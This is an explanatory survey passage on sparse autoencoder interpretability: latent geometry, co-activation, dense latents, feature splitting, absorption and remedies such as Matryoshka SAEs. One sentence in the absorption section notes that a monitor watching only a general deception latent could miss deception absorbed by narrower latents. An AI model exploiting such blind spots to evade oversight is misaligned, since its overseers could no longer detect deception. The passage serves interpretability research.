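Two features can have similar directions but different effects, or different directions but similar effects, because later layers don't use all directions equally. Suppose the rest of the model reads only the second of two coordinates. Then (0.95, 0.31) and (0.95, −0.31) have a cosine of 0.81 but opposite effects, while (0.95, 0.31) and (−0.95, 0.31) have a cosine of −0.81 but the same effect. Cases this extreme should be unusual, since a real model ignores few directions completely, but cosine still weights all coordinates equally, regardless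 of how much later layers use them.

### Do latents that are active together point the same way?

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) compared cosine with co-activation across a whole dictionary. They used a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents and an average L0 of 41, trained on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They ran the model on 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large public text collection, using at most 1,024 tokens from each. They divided the text into 256-token blocks and counted two latents as co-active if both exceeded a strength of 1 somewhere in the same block.

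They used these counts to compute an affinity for every pair of latents. They then sorted the latents into what they call lobes with spectral clustering, a standard method for splitting a network into tightly linked groups. The method did not use the decoder directions. With two lobes, one contained latents active mostly on code and mathematics, and the other contained latents active on English prose. With three, the prose lobe split into one for chat messages and parliamentary debates and another for scientific papers.

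The interesting question is whether latents in the same lobe also have similar directions. Li and colleagues tested this in two ways:

- They clustered the latents again, this time by cosine, and measured the mutual information between the two groupings, which is how much one reveals about the other. They then shuffled the labels of the cosine clusters to find out how much agreement arises by chance. The real agreement was 954 standard deviations above that.
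- They trained a classifier to predict a latent's lobe from its decoder direction and tested it on the fifth of the latents they had held back. It beat classifiers trained on random directions by 74 standard deviations.

Of the five measures of co-activation tested, phi matched the directions best. Pairs of latents that were close neighbours by cosine also had higher phi coefficients than random pairs, although the difference was smaller at layer 0 than at layer 12.

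The figure of 954 standard deviations measures how confidently we can rule out chance, not how strong the relationship is. With 16,384 latents, a correlation of only 0.1 would be about 13 standard deviations from chance. The comparisons are also easy to beat, because shuffled labels and random directions both remove every connection between a latent's direction and when it is active. A single broad contrast between code and prose would be enough to beat them.

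Part of the link between cosine and co-activation may come from the SAE itself. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, report that the encoder and decoder vectors of a Gemma Scope latent usually point in similar directions. Two latents with similar decoder directions therefore tend to have similar encoder vectors and to respond to the same activation vectors. A stricter test would be to train an SAE on random vectors with the same covariance as Gemma's activations, because any link found there could not be due to meaning.

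The result also holds at a coarse scale, with a handful of lobes for the whole dictionary. It is compatible with the report in the previous section that grouping latents by co-activation turned up no interesting small groups, because broad subject matter could shape the directions of thousands of latents while finer co-occurrence has little effect on them.

### Parallelograms that mostly weren't there

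The word vectors for "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" are supposed to form a parallelogram. Li and colleagues looked for the same pattern among SAE latents. Four directions a, b, c and d form a parallelogram if

b − a ≈ d − c

and a trapezoid if the two differences point the same way but have different lengths. For Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern, the shared difference would mean "capital of". They computed the differences between all pairs of vectors and grouped similar ones together, expecting each group to correspond to one relation.

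A search for similar differences between SAE directions found mostly noise. Such a search is hard because differences that subtract the same latent look alike, whatever the latents mean. If a, b and c are unit vectors at right angles to one another, b − a and c − a still have a cosine of 0.5, because both contain −a.

To find out what had gone wrong, Li and colleagues turned from SAE directions to the model's own activations in an early layer, using pairs of words with known relations. Those activations didn't form good parallelograms either. The differences between paired words' activations varied mainly with word length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words. They then applied linear discriminant analysis, which takes examples grouped by relation and finds the directions that best separate the groups relative to the spread within each group. Projecting the activations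 onto those directions made the parallelograms and trapezoids much clearer.

The clear parallelograms appeared in activations rather than SAE latents, and only after a projection fitted with labels. With more dimensions than examples, discriminant analysis can separate even randomly chosen groups, so clear parallelograms among word pairs left out of the fit would be much stronger evidence. The experiment does support the narrower claim that a property such as word length can hide a relation when we compare whole vectors, and the same could be true when we compare latents by cosine.

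### The shape of the whole dictionary

Li and colleagues also treated all the decoder directions as a cloud of points and measured its variance along each principal axis, given by the eigenvalues of the directions' covariance matrix. The sorted eigenvalues fell roughly as a power of their rank, with an exponent of −0.47 at layer 12, −0.24 at layer 0 and −0.25 at layer 24. If the directions were spread evenly, the leading eigenvalues would be nearly equal.

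With an exponent of −0.47, the 100th axis has about 11 percent of the variance of the first, and with −0.25 it has about 32 percent. For 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, it would have about 90 percent, according to random matrix theory. The directions in the middle of the model are therefore concentrated in fewer dimensions than those at either end. Li and colleagues tentatively suggest that middle layers compress information into fewer components.

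This makes 0.02 too strict as a benchmark for "unrelated". In an elongated cloud, two randomly chosen latents have larger cosines on average than two directions drawn evenly from the whole space. It is fairer to compare a pair's cosine with the distribution of cosines in the same dictionary. An uneven spectrum doesn't show that the latents form clusters, because a smooth, elongated cloud can have the same eigenvalues as a clustered one.

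Li and colleagues measured clustering separately, using "clustering entropy", which is the entropy of a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance minus the estimated entropy of the actual cloud. More clustering should make this difference larger. But in the same passage, they describe the middle layers as strongly clustered and as having reduced clustering entropy. These descriptions contradict each other under their definition, so it is unclear how clustering changes with depth.

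### What two-dimensional maps preserve

Most people first see the geometry of latents in a scatter plot where each dot is a latent. Li and colleagues credit Anthropic's researchers with making such maps in 2023 and 2024 and noticing neighbourhoods of related latents. In Claude 3 Sonnet, for instance, Templeton and colleagues found a latent for Alcatraz near the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The Anthropic maps used UMAP, while Li and colleagues used t-SNE, an older method.

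t-SNE converts the distances from each latent to all the others into probabilities that fall quickly with distance. It chooses a separate scale for every latent, so that each has about the same effective number of neighbours. It then moves dots around a plane until the same calculation there gives similar probabilities. The penalty is heavy when true neighbours end up far apart and light when strangers end up side by side. UMAP links each latent to its nearest neighbours, then pulls linked dots together and pushes randomly chosen dots apart.

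Both methods are designed to preserve which latents are near which, but they can't do so completely. The squared distance between two directions of length 1 is 2 − 2cos(i, j), so every pair of orthogonal directions is the same distance apart, about 1.41. In 2,304 dimensions, up to 2,304 directions can all be orthogonal to one another, but in a plane, at most three points can all be equally far apart. Any flat map of a nearly orthogonal dictionary therefore has to introduce differences in distance that aren't in the original space.

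Other things to distrust follow from how the methods work:

- **The size of a cluster.** Since the scale adapts to each latent's surroundings, a tight group and a loose one can take up the same area.
- **The gap between clusters.** Neither method tries hard to keep long distances accurate, so two clusters on opposite sides of the map may be no less similar than two adjacent ones.
- **The clusters themselves.** With a small number of neighbours, both methods can produce clumps from random points.
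- **Opposite directions.** Two latents with a cosine near −1 lie on the same line, but the map treats them as being as far apart as possible.

In the Anthropic example, one can reasonably conclude that the Golden Gate Bridge and Alcatraz latents have a higher cosine than most pairs. One can't draw a similar conclusion from a gap between the San Francisco cluster and another cluster, or from an empty patch. A better check is to list a latent's nearest neighbours by cosine in the full space, which takes one matrix multiplication.

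Li and colleagues avoid this problem because they did not use the map to find their lobes. They coloured the features by co-activation, positioned them with t-SNE, and ran the statistical tests on the original directions.

A map can also arrange latents by their descriptions instead of their decoder directions. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) does this for 36,864 latents from SmolLM2, a small language model. A language model described each latent from the 16 texts that activated it most strongly. A second model turned each description into a vector, and a hierarchical version of UMAP arranged the vectors. Latents with similar descriptions are therefore neighbours, even if their directions are orthogonal. This is convenient for browsing, and Marcílio-Jr and Eler used the map to get from a large group about punctuation to a rare latent for dashes.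 But a latent with a wrong description will appear in the wrong place.

### Dense latents and their opposites

Gemma Scope 2's training penalised latents that are active on a large share of tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) call a latent **dense** if it is active on more than 10 percent of tokens, and argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that dense latents reflect something real in the residual stream.

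To test this, they trained SAEs on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, its last. They then removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents' directions from the activation vectors and trained new SAEs on what was left. Very few dense latents appeared. When they instead removed a subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the dense latents reappeared. The result was the same for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

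The directions of dense latents have a striking arrangement. Most of them come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Sun and colleagues score a latent by its best match among all the others:

sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

where e is an encoder vector and d a decoder direction. For an opposed pair both cosines are close to −1, so the product is close to 1. Two identical latents would score 1 as well, but the researchers checked and found no such duplicates. Most latents active on more than 30 percent of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern appeared in both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and in GPT-2 as well as Gemma.

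An SAE would need such pairs because latent strengths can't be negative. A quantity that varies in both directions from its average, such as whether a token comes early or late in a sentence, needs one latent for values above the average and another for values below it. The two latents describe a single variable, yet they have the lowest possible cosine and are almost never active together. If each is active on 40 percent of tokens and they never overlap, phi is −0.67. A search for related latents therefore needs to include large negative values of both measures as well as large positive ones.

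Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B by what they track. Some track a token's position in its sentence, paragraph or text. In early layers, some distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words such as "the" and "in". In the last layer, 21 dense latents promote or suppress next tokens that start with a particular letter.

Another group in the last layer lies in directions that hardly affect any token's score directly. These latents make up only 0.4 percent of all latents in that layer but 40 percent of the dense ones. Removing one pair of them made the model's predictions more confident. The likely mechanism is normalisation. The model rescales the final vector by its length before computing the scores, so a large component that no score depends on makes the vector longer and shrinks everything else. The effect became much smaller when Sun and colleagues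 held the rescaling factor fixed. Some of these latents therefore change the model's confidence in every prediction, an effect that can't be seen from the tokens they promote.

The most puzzling group appears in the middle layers. In one text, a latent at layer 12 was active on facts about a casino, and the opposite latent was active on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two latents were active on healthcare and on a press conference. Sun and colleagues pushed the model towards one latent or the other and had a second language model judge whether the continuation resembled passages that had activated that latent. The judge found 4 percent of cases unclear when the passages came from the same text and 71 percent when they came from other texts. The pair seems to mark which of two topics in the current text is being discussed, without having a fixed meaning of its own, although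 Sun and colleagues can't rule out an abstract meaning that nobody has recognised.

The removal experiment shows that dense latents come from the activations and aren't just an accident of training, but it doesn't show that each one is a feature. Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of them and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. They also point out that when several latents are often active together, an SAE could rebuild the same subspace equally well from rotated directions. The subspace may therefore be real even if the individual latents are arbitrary. If so, penalising dense latents doesn't remove the information from the activations, and the SAE has to represent it with latents that are active less often or leave it in the reconstruction error.

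### Predicting effects from the weights

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) states that evaluations of SAEs rely mainly on correlational measures. Cosine and co-activation have the same limitation, since computing them doesn't involve changing the model. Measuring effects by removing every latent on many prompts takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful to predict them directly from the weights.

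Liu and Deng propose a way to do this without any text. They multiply a latent's encoder vector by the model's table of token embeddings to score how strongly each input token should activate the latent. They then normalise its decoder direction and multiply it by the output matrix to score how much the latent should promote each next token. Comparing these scores for two latents would give a version of effect similarity that takes little compute but leaves out everything the later layers do.

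Liu and Deng call a latent "semantic" if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and embeddings and a few tokens dominate the scores. On average, about 24 percent of latents in Gemma 2 2B and 26 percent in Gemma 2 9B passed this test for output tokens, with more passing in the early and late layers than in the middle. These percentages depend heavily on the cutoffs, because Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the median of a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, so at most half the latents in that layer could pass. The pattern across layers is more reliable, since it barely changed when they moved the cutoffs.

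Gemma uses the same matrix for input and output tokens, so the two tests gave similar results. Llama 3.1 8B has separate matrices, and its results differed between the tests. In its first layers, a large share of latents responded to a coherent set of input tokens, but almost none promoted a coherent set of output tokens. In the last layer, more than half passed the output test and hardly any passed the input test. Around layer 11, fewer than 1 percent passed either test. A label based on what activates an early Llama latent therefore gives little indication of which token it promotes. But these rates are for whole layers, so they don't show how often an individual latent promotes something other than what activates it.

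Liu and Deng checked the predictions by removing 100 semantic latents per layer, each on the prompt that activated it most strongly, and measuring how much the score of the latent's top token changed. They compared each one with a non-semantic latent that was active at the same position and wrote a vector of similar length. The semantic latent had the larger effect in 88 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for the semantic latents and 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison latents. In the last few layers, the effect follows almost directly from the vector the latent writes, because little computation remains to alter it. These effects are also a best case, since most prompts activate a latent much less strongly.

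Many latents that promote no particular token act through attention instead, so a list of promoted tokens would miss most of what they do. Liu and Deng calculated how each decoder direction would change the queries and keys of the next layer's attention heads. They flagged latents that they predicted would direct nearly all of a head's attention to a few other latents, and removed them as before. The median effect on attention was at least 43 times that of removing a matched latent. In Gemma, latents outside the semantic group tended to take part in attention more than those inside it.

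### One latent with many effects

A latent's average effect is a useful summary only if the latent does roughly the same thing on every prompt. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* with three SAEs trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each with about 65,000 latents. For each latent, they compared the logits with and without the latent on up to 64 prompts. Both runs used the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original vector, so the only difference between them was the latent.

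Removing a latent always changes the activation vector along the same line, by −zᵢdᵢ. Any variation in the direction of the final effect must therefore come from the layers after the SAE. Hoang and colleagues measured the agreement between prompts as

C = average of cos(Δᵢ(c), Δᵢ(c′)) over all pairs of different prompts

If C is high, the latent pushes the logits in the same direction on every prompt. A low C is ambiguous. If the latent pushes one way on half of 64 prompts and exactly the opposite way on the other half, C is about −0.02, almost the same as if all the effects were unrelated. The researchers therefore also tested for opposite effects along one line, for several distinct directions, and for effects confined to a few dimensions.

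To find what they call pointer-like latents, they used tasks whose answer depends on the prompt, such as copying the word that followed an earlier sequence or completing a rule about invented creatures, and kept the latents active on at least 90 percent of the examples. To find value-like latents, they used questions about which country a city is in, and kept the latents that a search procedure selected for swapping one country for another.

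The pointer-like latents clearly affect the model's accuracy. Removing nine of them from the TopK SAE lowered accuracy on one task from 100 to 18.4 percent, while removing nine other latents with similar activation frequency and strength left it at 93.6 percent on average. Matched latents like these are the stronger kind of control. In all 12 combinations of task and SAE, removing the pointer-like latents reduced accuracy more than removing the controls.

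Very few latents of either kind had a consistent effect. The table adds up the three SAEs and leaves out latents with fewer than eight usable prompts:

| Effect across prompts | Pointer-like | Value-like |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | 3 | 25 |
| A few dimensions | 3 | 2,032 |
| Opposite or several distinct directions | 0 | 26 |
| Diffuse | 74 | 2,589 |
| No pattern assigned | 159 | 5,960 |
| Total | 239 | 10,632 |

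The pointer-like column counts some latents more than once because they were active in several tasks. Pointer-like latents are active on nearly every example and the model needs them, but only three of the 239 selections push the output in a constant direction. This is because a latent that helps to copy a word has to change its effect with the word. The selection also favours this result, since a latent that always promoted the same token would be of little use on tasks with so many different answers.

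The value-like result is more surprising, because one might expect a latent for France to promote much the same words everywhere. About 19 percent of value-like latents had effects within a few dimensions, but only 0.2 percent had effects along a single direction. Some of these latents may not be value-like, though. The search selected 12,900 latents in the ReLU SAE, a fifth of its dictionary, and they probably don't all represent countries. That SAE also supplied most of the latents counted as value-like. Only 14 percent of its selected latents had effects within a few dimensions, compared with 36 percent for the TopK SAE and 30 percent for the Matryoshka SAE.

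More than half of the latents in each group were assigned no pattern, and Hoang and colleagues warn against extending their conclusions to those latents. Their map of value-like effects omits them, which makes the structure look more common than it is. The study also covers only one layer of one small model. An effect that looks diffuse in the logits might still be simple a layer or two after the SAE. They suggest testing this by measuring effects at successive layers.

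If a latent's effects vary from prompt to prompt, the similarity between two latents' average effects depends on which prompts are averaged. Comparing both latents on the same prompts would solve this, but latents for two different weekdays are never active on the same token. Comparing those would require pairs of prompts that differ only in the day, and the result would hold only for prompts of that kind.

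## How features divide and nest as dictionaries grow

An SAE with 65,000 latents describes the same activations differently from one with 16,000. Suppose the smaller dictionary has a latent for words that start with S. Several things can happen to it in a larger one:

- **Feature splitting** replaces it with narrower latents, such as one for capital S and one for lowercase s. Together they cover the same words.
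- **Absorption** leaves the S latent in place but inactive on certain words, such as "short". A latent for the word "short" is active instead, and its decoder direction includes part of the direction for S.
- **Composition** produces a latent for a combination of features that vary independently, such as S words in French text. The smaller dictionary would use one latent for S and another for French.

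Splitting and composition can be hard to tell apart. If the model has one feature for the letter S and another for capitals, a capital-S latent is a composition of the two. If the model has a separate feature for capital S, the split makes the dictionary match the model's features more closely. Absorption is easy to overlook because the example texts for the S latent all contain S words, and none of them shows the S words on which the latent fails to fire.

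### Splitting in a one-layer model

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) first described splitting in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained dictionaries of several sizes on the activations of the 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer. The dictionary with 512 latents had a single latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

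Of the three, one responded more strongly to letters and another to digits. The third, which was harder to explain at first, responded to base64 that decodes into readable text. The digit latent also gave less weight to digits as the next token. The tokeniser merges neighbouring digits, so a single-digit token is unlikely to come before another digit. The finer latents here picked up a distinction that matters for prediction.

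As dictionaries grew, latents merged as well as split, so a narrow latent in a larger dictionary could correspond to several broad ones in a smaller dictionary. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of features that the method would return if dictionary size were unlimited. Similar features would have similar directions, and a small dictionary would cover each cluster of them with one broad latent. If so, a small dictionary summarizes a large one, and choosing the right size matters less than it might seem.

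### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove that absorption can lower an SAE's training loss when one feature never occurs without another. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for the word "short", with both at length 1 and at right angles. The activation vector is s for other S words and s + w for "short". A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

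| | Reads along | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| S latent | s − δw | s |
| "short" latent | w | w + δs |

On other S words, the S latent has strength 1 and the "short" latent is off, whatever the value of δ. On "short", their strengths are 1 − δ and 1, so the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)s + (w + δs) = s + w

This is exact for every δ, but the total strength falls from 2 with no absorption to 1 with full absorption. An L1 penalty therefore pushes δ towards 1, where the S latent is off.

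In the proof, the second decoder column can grow longer than 1, which isn't allowed in most L1-trained SAEs. If we rescale the column to length 1, the "short" latent must have a strength of √(1 + δ²), and the total strength falls only from 2 to 1.41, so the incentive for absorption is weaker but still present. Partial absorption doesn't reduce an L0 penalty in this example, but full absorption does, because it cuts the number of active latents from two to one. In a TopK SAE, full absorption frees a place for another latent.

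Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial vectors built from four orthogonal features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When feature 1 could occur only alongside feature 0, the latent for feature 0 switched off whenever feature 1 was present. Neither superposition nor a wrong number of latents can explain this failure, because the features were not in superposition and the SAE had as many latents as there were features.

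Absorption was often only partial when the parent feature varied in strength. When the parent and child features both had a strength of 1, the parent's latent had a strength of 0.22. When the parent feature had a strength of 0.75, its latent switched off completely. A BatchTopK SAE trained on 12 features also showed absorption.

### The missing S in Gemma

To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to give. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the new word's activation vector. They then searched each Gemma Scope residual-stream SAE with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents for the latent that best matched each probe. None of the SAEs identified first letters as well as the probes did.

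In one SAE at layer 3, latent 6510 identified words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81 but was inactive on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 activated about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of the S direction. Removing latent 1085 greatly reduced the model's preference for the letter S, but removing only the part of its direction that did not lie along the probe had no significant effect. This shows that the model was getting the letter from the part along the probe, which latent 1085 had absorbed.

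To measure how common absorption is, they took words that the probe classified correctly but on which every latent for the letter was off. They counted a word as absorbed if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the answer and that latent's direction overlapped at least slightly with the probe. The **absorption rate** is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

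Every SAE tested showed some absorption, including those trained for the study on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma Scope, the rate was higher for larger dictionaries and sparser codes. It varied widely between letters but had no obvious pattern across layers. These rates are probably underestimates, because the measure excludes words on which several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent is weakly active.

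The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has copied the letter to the position where the model will answer. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, drops the ablation and calculates how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction. This works in later layers, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the contribution.

First letters may be an unusually bad case, because every word has one and a latent for a particular word always implies its first letter. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts. In practice, a general latent for deception, for example, could be inactive on the kinds of deception that have their own narrower latents, so anyone monitoring only the general latent would miss them.

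### Do larger dictionaries approach the true units?

Bricken and colleagues' conjecture rests on the assumptions that the model has a definite set of features, that small dictionaries miss some of them or lump them together, and that additional latents represent the real features the small dictionaries lacked. Nobody can check the first assumption directly without an independent list of the model's features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested the other two on GPT-2 Small SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents and on two Gemma Scope SAEs.

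Leask and colleagues' first method, **SAE stitching**, adds a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had the information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so they used cosine similarity instead. In GPT-2, they called a latent from the larger SAE "novel" if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7, and a "reconstruction latent" otherwise.

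By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 latents (43 percent) in the second-smallest SAE were novel compared with the smallest. Between two SAEs of the same size, the figure is about 6 percent. Adding all 657 to the smaller SAE reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10 percent. One of them responds to "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller SAE had cosine similarities to it of only about 0.3. Small dictionaries therefore seem to miss some features altogether.

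The reconstruction latents fit the conjecture less well. Some closely resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, which suggests that they are compositions of those latents. Leask and colleagues use coloured shapes to illustrate why sparsity encourages composition. Three latents for colours and three for shapes can describe any combination, such as a blue square, with two active latents. Nine latents, one for each combination, need only one active latent per object but add no new information. Some of the latents that the cutoff classed as novel may also be compositions, because an equal mixture of three orthogonal directions has a cosine similarity of just 0.58 with each of them.

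Leask and colleagues tested whether latents in large dictionaries can be broken down by training a **meta-SAE**, an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and rebuilt each of the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 SAE from about four of them. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. The parts also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs about the same size as the meta-SAE.

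The meta-SAE result is good evidence that latents in large dictionaries share components, but weaker evidence that the model represents Einstein by combining those components. The meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions, and the rest may include whatever separates Einstein from other famous German scientists. Bricken and colleagues' picture also predicts some shared components. If the directions for many physicists lie close together, a single direction through the middle of the cluster will account for part of each, even if every physicist has a separate feature.

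*Tree SAE* (2026) measures composition by finding each latent's highest cosine similarity with any other latent and averaging the results. This measure raises a similar doubt, because a high average could come from redundant latents or from features that are close together in the model.

Absorption is a better argument against the conjecture because it undermines the assumption that adding latents brings the dictionary closer to the underlying features. The four-latent SAE had enough latents and still learned the wrong ones, and in Gemma Scope the larger dictionaries had more absorption. Adding latents supplies missing information, but latents that don't match the underlying features can still score better on the training objective. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes for each task. In their tests, dictionary size affected the accuracy of single-latent classifiers differently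 across datasets.

### Right angles and simplices

If an SAE can blur the line between a parent feature and its child, the geometry of the model might help to restore it. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, predict a specific arrangement:

mammal = animal + offset, where animal · offset = 0

Every animal should have the same reading along the "animal" direction, so moving from "animal" to "mammal" must leave that reading unchanged. The step between them therefore has no component along "animal". The full vector for "mammal" is the "animal" vector plus this step, so it still overlaps with "animal", with a cosine of 0.71 if the two parts are equally long. The component and cosine are both calculated using a dot product taken after rescaling the space so that the vectors for output words vary equally in every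 direction.

Categories at the same level, such as mammals, birds, reptiles and fish, should form a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four. Park and colleagues prove this assuming the model can assign any combination of probabilities to the categories. They tested the right angles on Gemma 2B, using the noun hierarchy from the lexical database WordNet. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) reports similar shapes for related languages, roughly at right angles to the direction for their language family.

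According to *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, however, the same right angles and shapes appear practically everywhere, including where there is no hierarchy. A small example shows how this can happen. Take four unrelated words whose vectors are at right angles and have length 1. Call all four "animals" and the first two "mammals", and represent each group by its average:

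animals = (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), mammals = (½, ½, 0, 0)

The difference is (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), which is orthogonal to the vector for "animals" even though the groups are meaningless. Simplices arise even more easily, since any three points that don't lie on a line form a triangle. Unrelated words in a space with thousands of dimensions are often nearly orthogonal, so a convincing test has to compare real categories with random groups nested in the same way.

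Decoder directions are also unreliable evidence of this geometry. In the absorption example, the "short" latent writes w + δs. With no absorption (δ = 0), it writes only the offset w, which is orthogonal to the parent s. With full absorption (δ = 1), it writes w + s, which is Park and colleagues' complete child vector. With δ = 0.5, neither the latent's direction nor its difference from the parent is orthogonal to the parent. The angles therefore depend on how the SAE divides the parent between its latents, even though the model's own geometry is the same in all three cases.

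Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, examined this using artificial data with a known hierarchy. They required directions at different levels to be orthogonal but let directions at the same level overlap. This is stricter than Park and colleagues' prediction, which relates a category only to its own descendants. Existing SAEs, including one designed for hierarchies, did not reproduce the arrangement faithfully. So an SAE's dictionary might well lack the predicted geometry even if the language model has it.

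### Matryoshka SAEs

One remedy changes the loss so that general latents have to remain useful by themselves. Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and choose a series of sizes, for example 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000. The encoder computes one sparse code as usual. The decoder then makes several reconstructions, from the first 2,000 latents, the first 8,000 and all 32,000, and the loss adds up their errors:

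loss = Σ ‖h − ĥₘ‖², summed over the sizes m

where ĥₘ uses only the first m latents. The name comes from Russian nesting dolls. The sizes can stay fixed or change at random from batch to batch.

Suppose the S latent is among the first 2,000 and the "short" latent comes later. The first reconstruction of "short" can't use the later latent, so its squared error is

‖(s + w) − (1 − δ)s‖² = 1 + δ²

Absorption now makes the early reconstruction worse. With an L1 penalty of weight λ and this one additional reconstruction, absorption changes the loss on "short" by δ² − λδ, using the strengths from Chanin and colleagues' proof. The loss is lowest at δ = λ/2 instead of δ = 1. With λ = 0.1, the S latent would keep 95 percent of its strength. Matryoshka SAEs usually use BatchTopK, so absorption frees a place in the code instead of reducing a penalty, but it still worsens the early reconstruction.

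If the parent and child latents are both among the first 2,000, every reconstruction can use both, and nothing discourages absorption between them. The method discourages absorption only when a boundary between sizes separates the parent from the child, and the researcher chooses those boundaries without knowing the hierarchy.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes Matryoshka SAEs as the best or nearly the best design for finding known concepts with a few latents and for removing chosen concepts or misleading cues. Their performance on these tasks improves or stays stable as the dictionary grows. According to the same paper, however, they don't reliably learn the same useful features at different sparsity levels or in different training runs. They also reconstruct activations less accurately, because the weights that work best across all the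 sizes together will generally not be the best ones for the full dictionary.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) builds in the hierarchy more directly. A small SAE learns general latents, each of which can switch on a separate small SAE for its subcategories. The design follows Park and colleagues in giving each category its own direction and a subspace for its members.

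### Choosing latents one at a time

Costa and colleagues change the encoder instead. Their SAE, called MP-SAE, uses matching pursuit both in training and afterwards, so its dictionary adapts to the search. Write r for the residual, which starts as the activation vector minus a learned bias. Each step picks the direction d with the largest dot product with r and subtracts its contribution:

new r = r − (d·r)d

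The encoder repeats this for a set number of steps. Since d has length 1, the new residual is exactly orthogonal to d, so the next latent must capture something that d could not. Suppose the first step selects "animal". If the offsets for mammals, birds and fish are orthogonal to "animal", subtracting it does not change them, and the next step can compare them without interference from their parent. The three offsets can overlap, as they may in Park and colleagues' geometry.

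On artificial tree-structured data, MP-SAE was the only design that preserved both the similarities within each level and the separation between levels. Costa and colleagues also tried it on trained vision and vision-language models, including DINOv2 and CLIP, and found features that one-pass encoders missed. These tests support the idea that a sequential encoder suits hierarchies, but they don't show how much it would help with language models.

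Each step of the procedure reduces the squared length of the residual by (d·r)², so the error never increases. One can therefore run fewer or more steps without retraining, unlike with a TopK SAE. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a companion study of the same design, shows this steady fall in error empirically.

The main drawback is the extra computation. A code with 100 active latents takes about 100 successive comparisons with the whole dictionary, whereas an ordinary encoder makes a single pass. As with other powerful encoders, the method might also find features the model can't use, which was one reason Bricken and colleagues rejected step-by-step methods. Costa and colleagues, by contrast, consider it an advantage to find features that no single linear step can detect.

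Matching pursuit also keeps the original incentive for absorption. If the dictionary contains the combined direction (s + w)/√2, its dot product with "short" is 1.41, compared with 1 for s or w alone, so the encoder selects it first. The residual is then zero, and the S latent stays off. Separate directions would take two steps, so training still favors the combined direction when steps are limited.

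## Features that need more than one direction

Weekdays are hard to store along a single direction, because Monday and Sunday end up at opposite ends even though Monday follows Sunday. Giving each day its own direction avoids this problem, but it doesn't record the order of the days unless the angles between the directions happen to reflect it. A circle records the order and puts Sunday next to Monday, but it takes up two dimensions. Weekdays are therefore an exception to the claim that every feature has a single direction if the circle is one feature, but not if it is a convenient arrangement of seven.

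### When a feature cannot be split

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, propose a way to tell one feature with several dimensions from several features with one dimension each. For them, a d-dimensional feature assigns a point in d-dimensional space to every input on which it is active. The feature is **reducible** if some rotation and shift of that space splits the coordinates into two groups, a and b, that meet one of two conditions:

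- **Independence.** Knowing a reveals nothing about b, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The latitude and longitude of places mentioned in text may come close to this.
- **Mixture.** The two groups are never active at the same time. A code that gives each breed of dog its own direction is an example.

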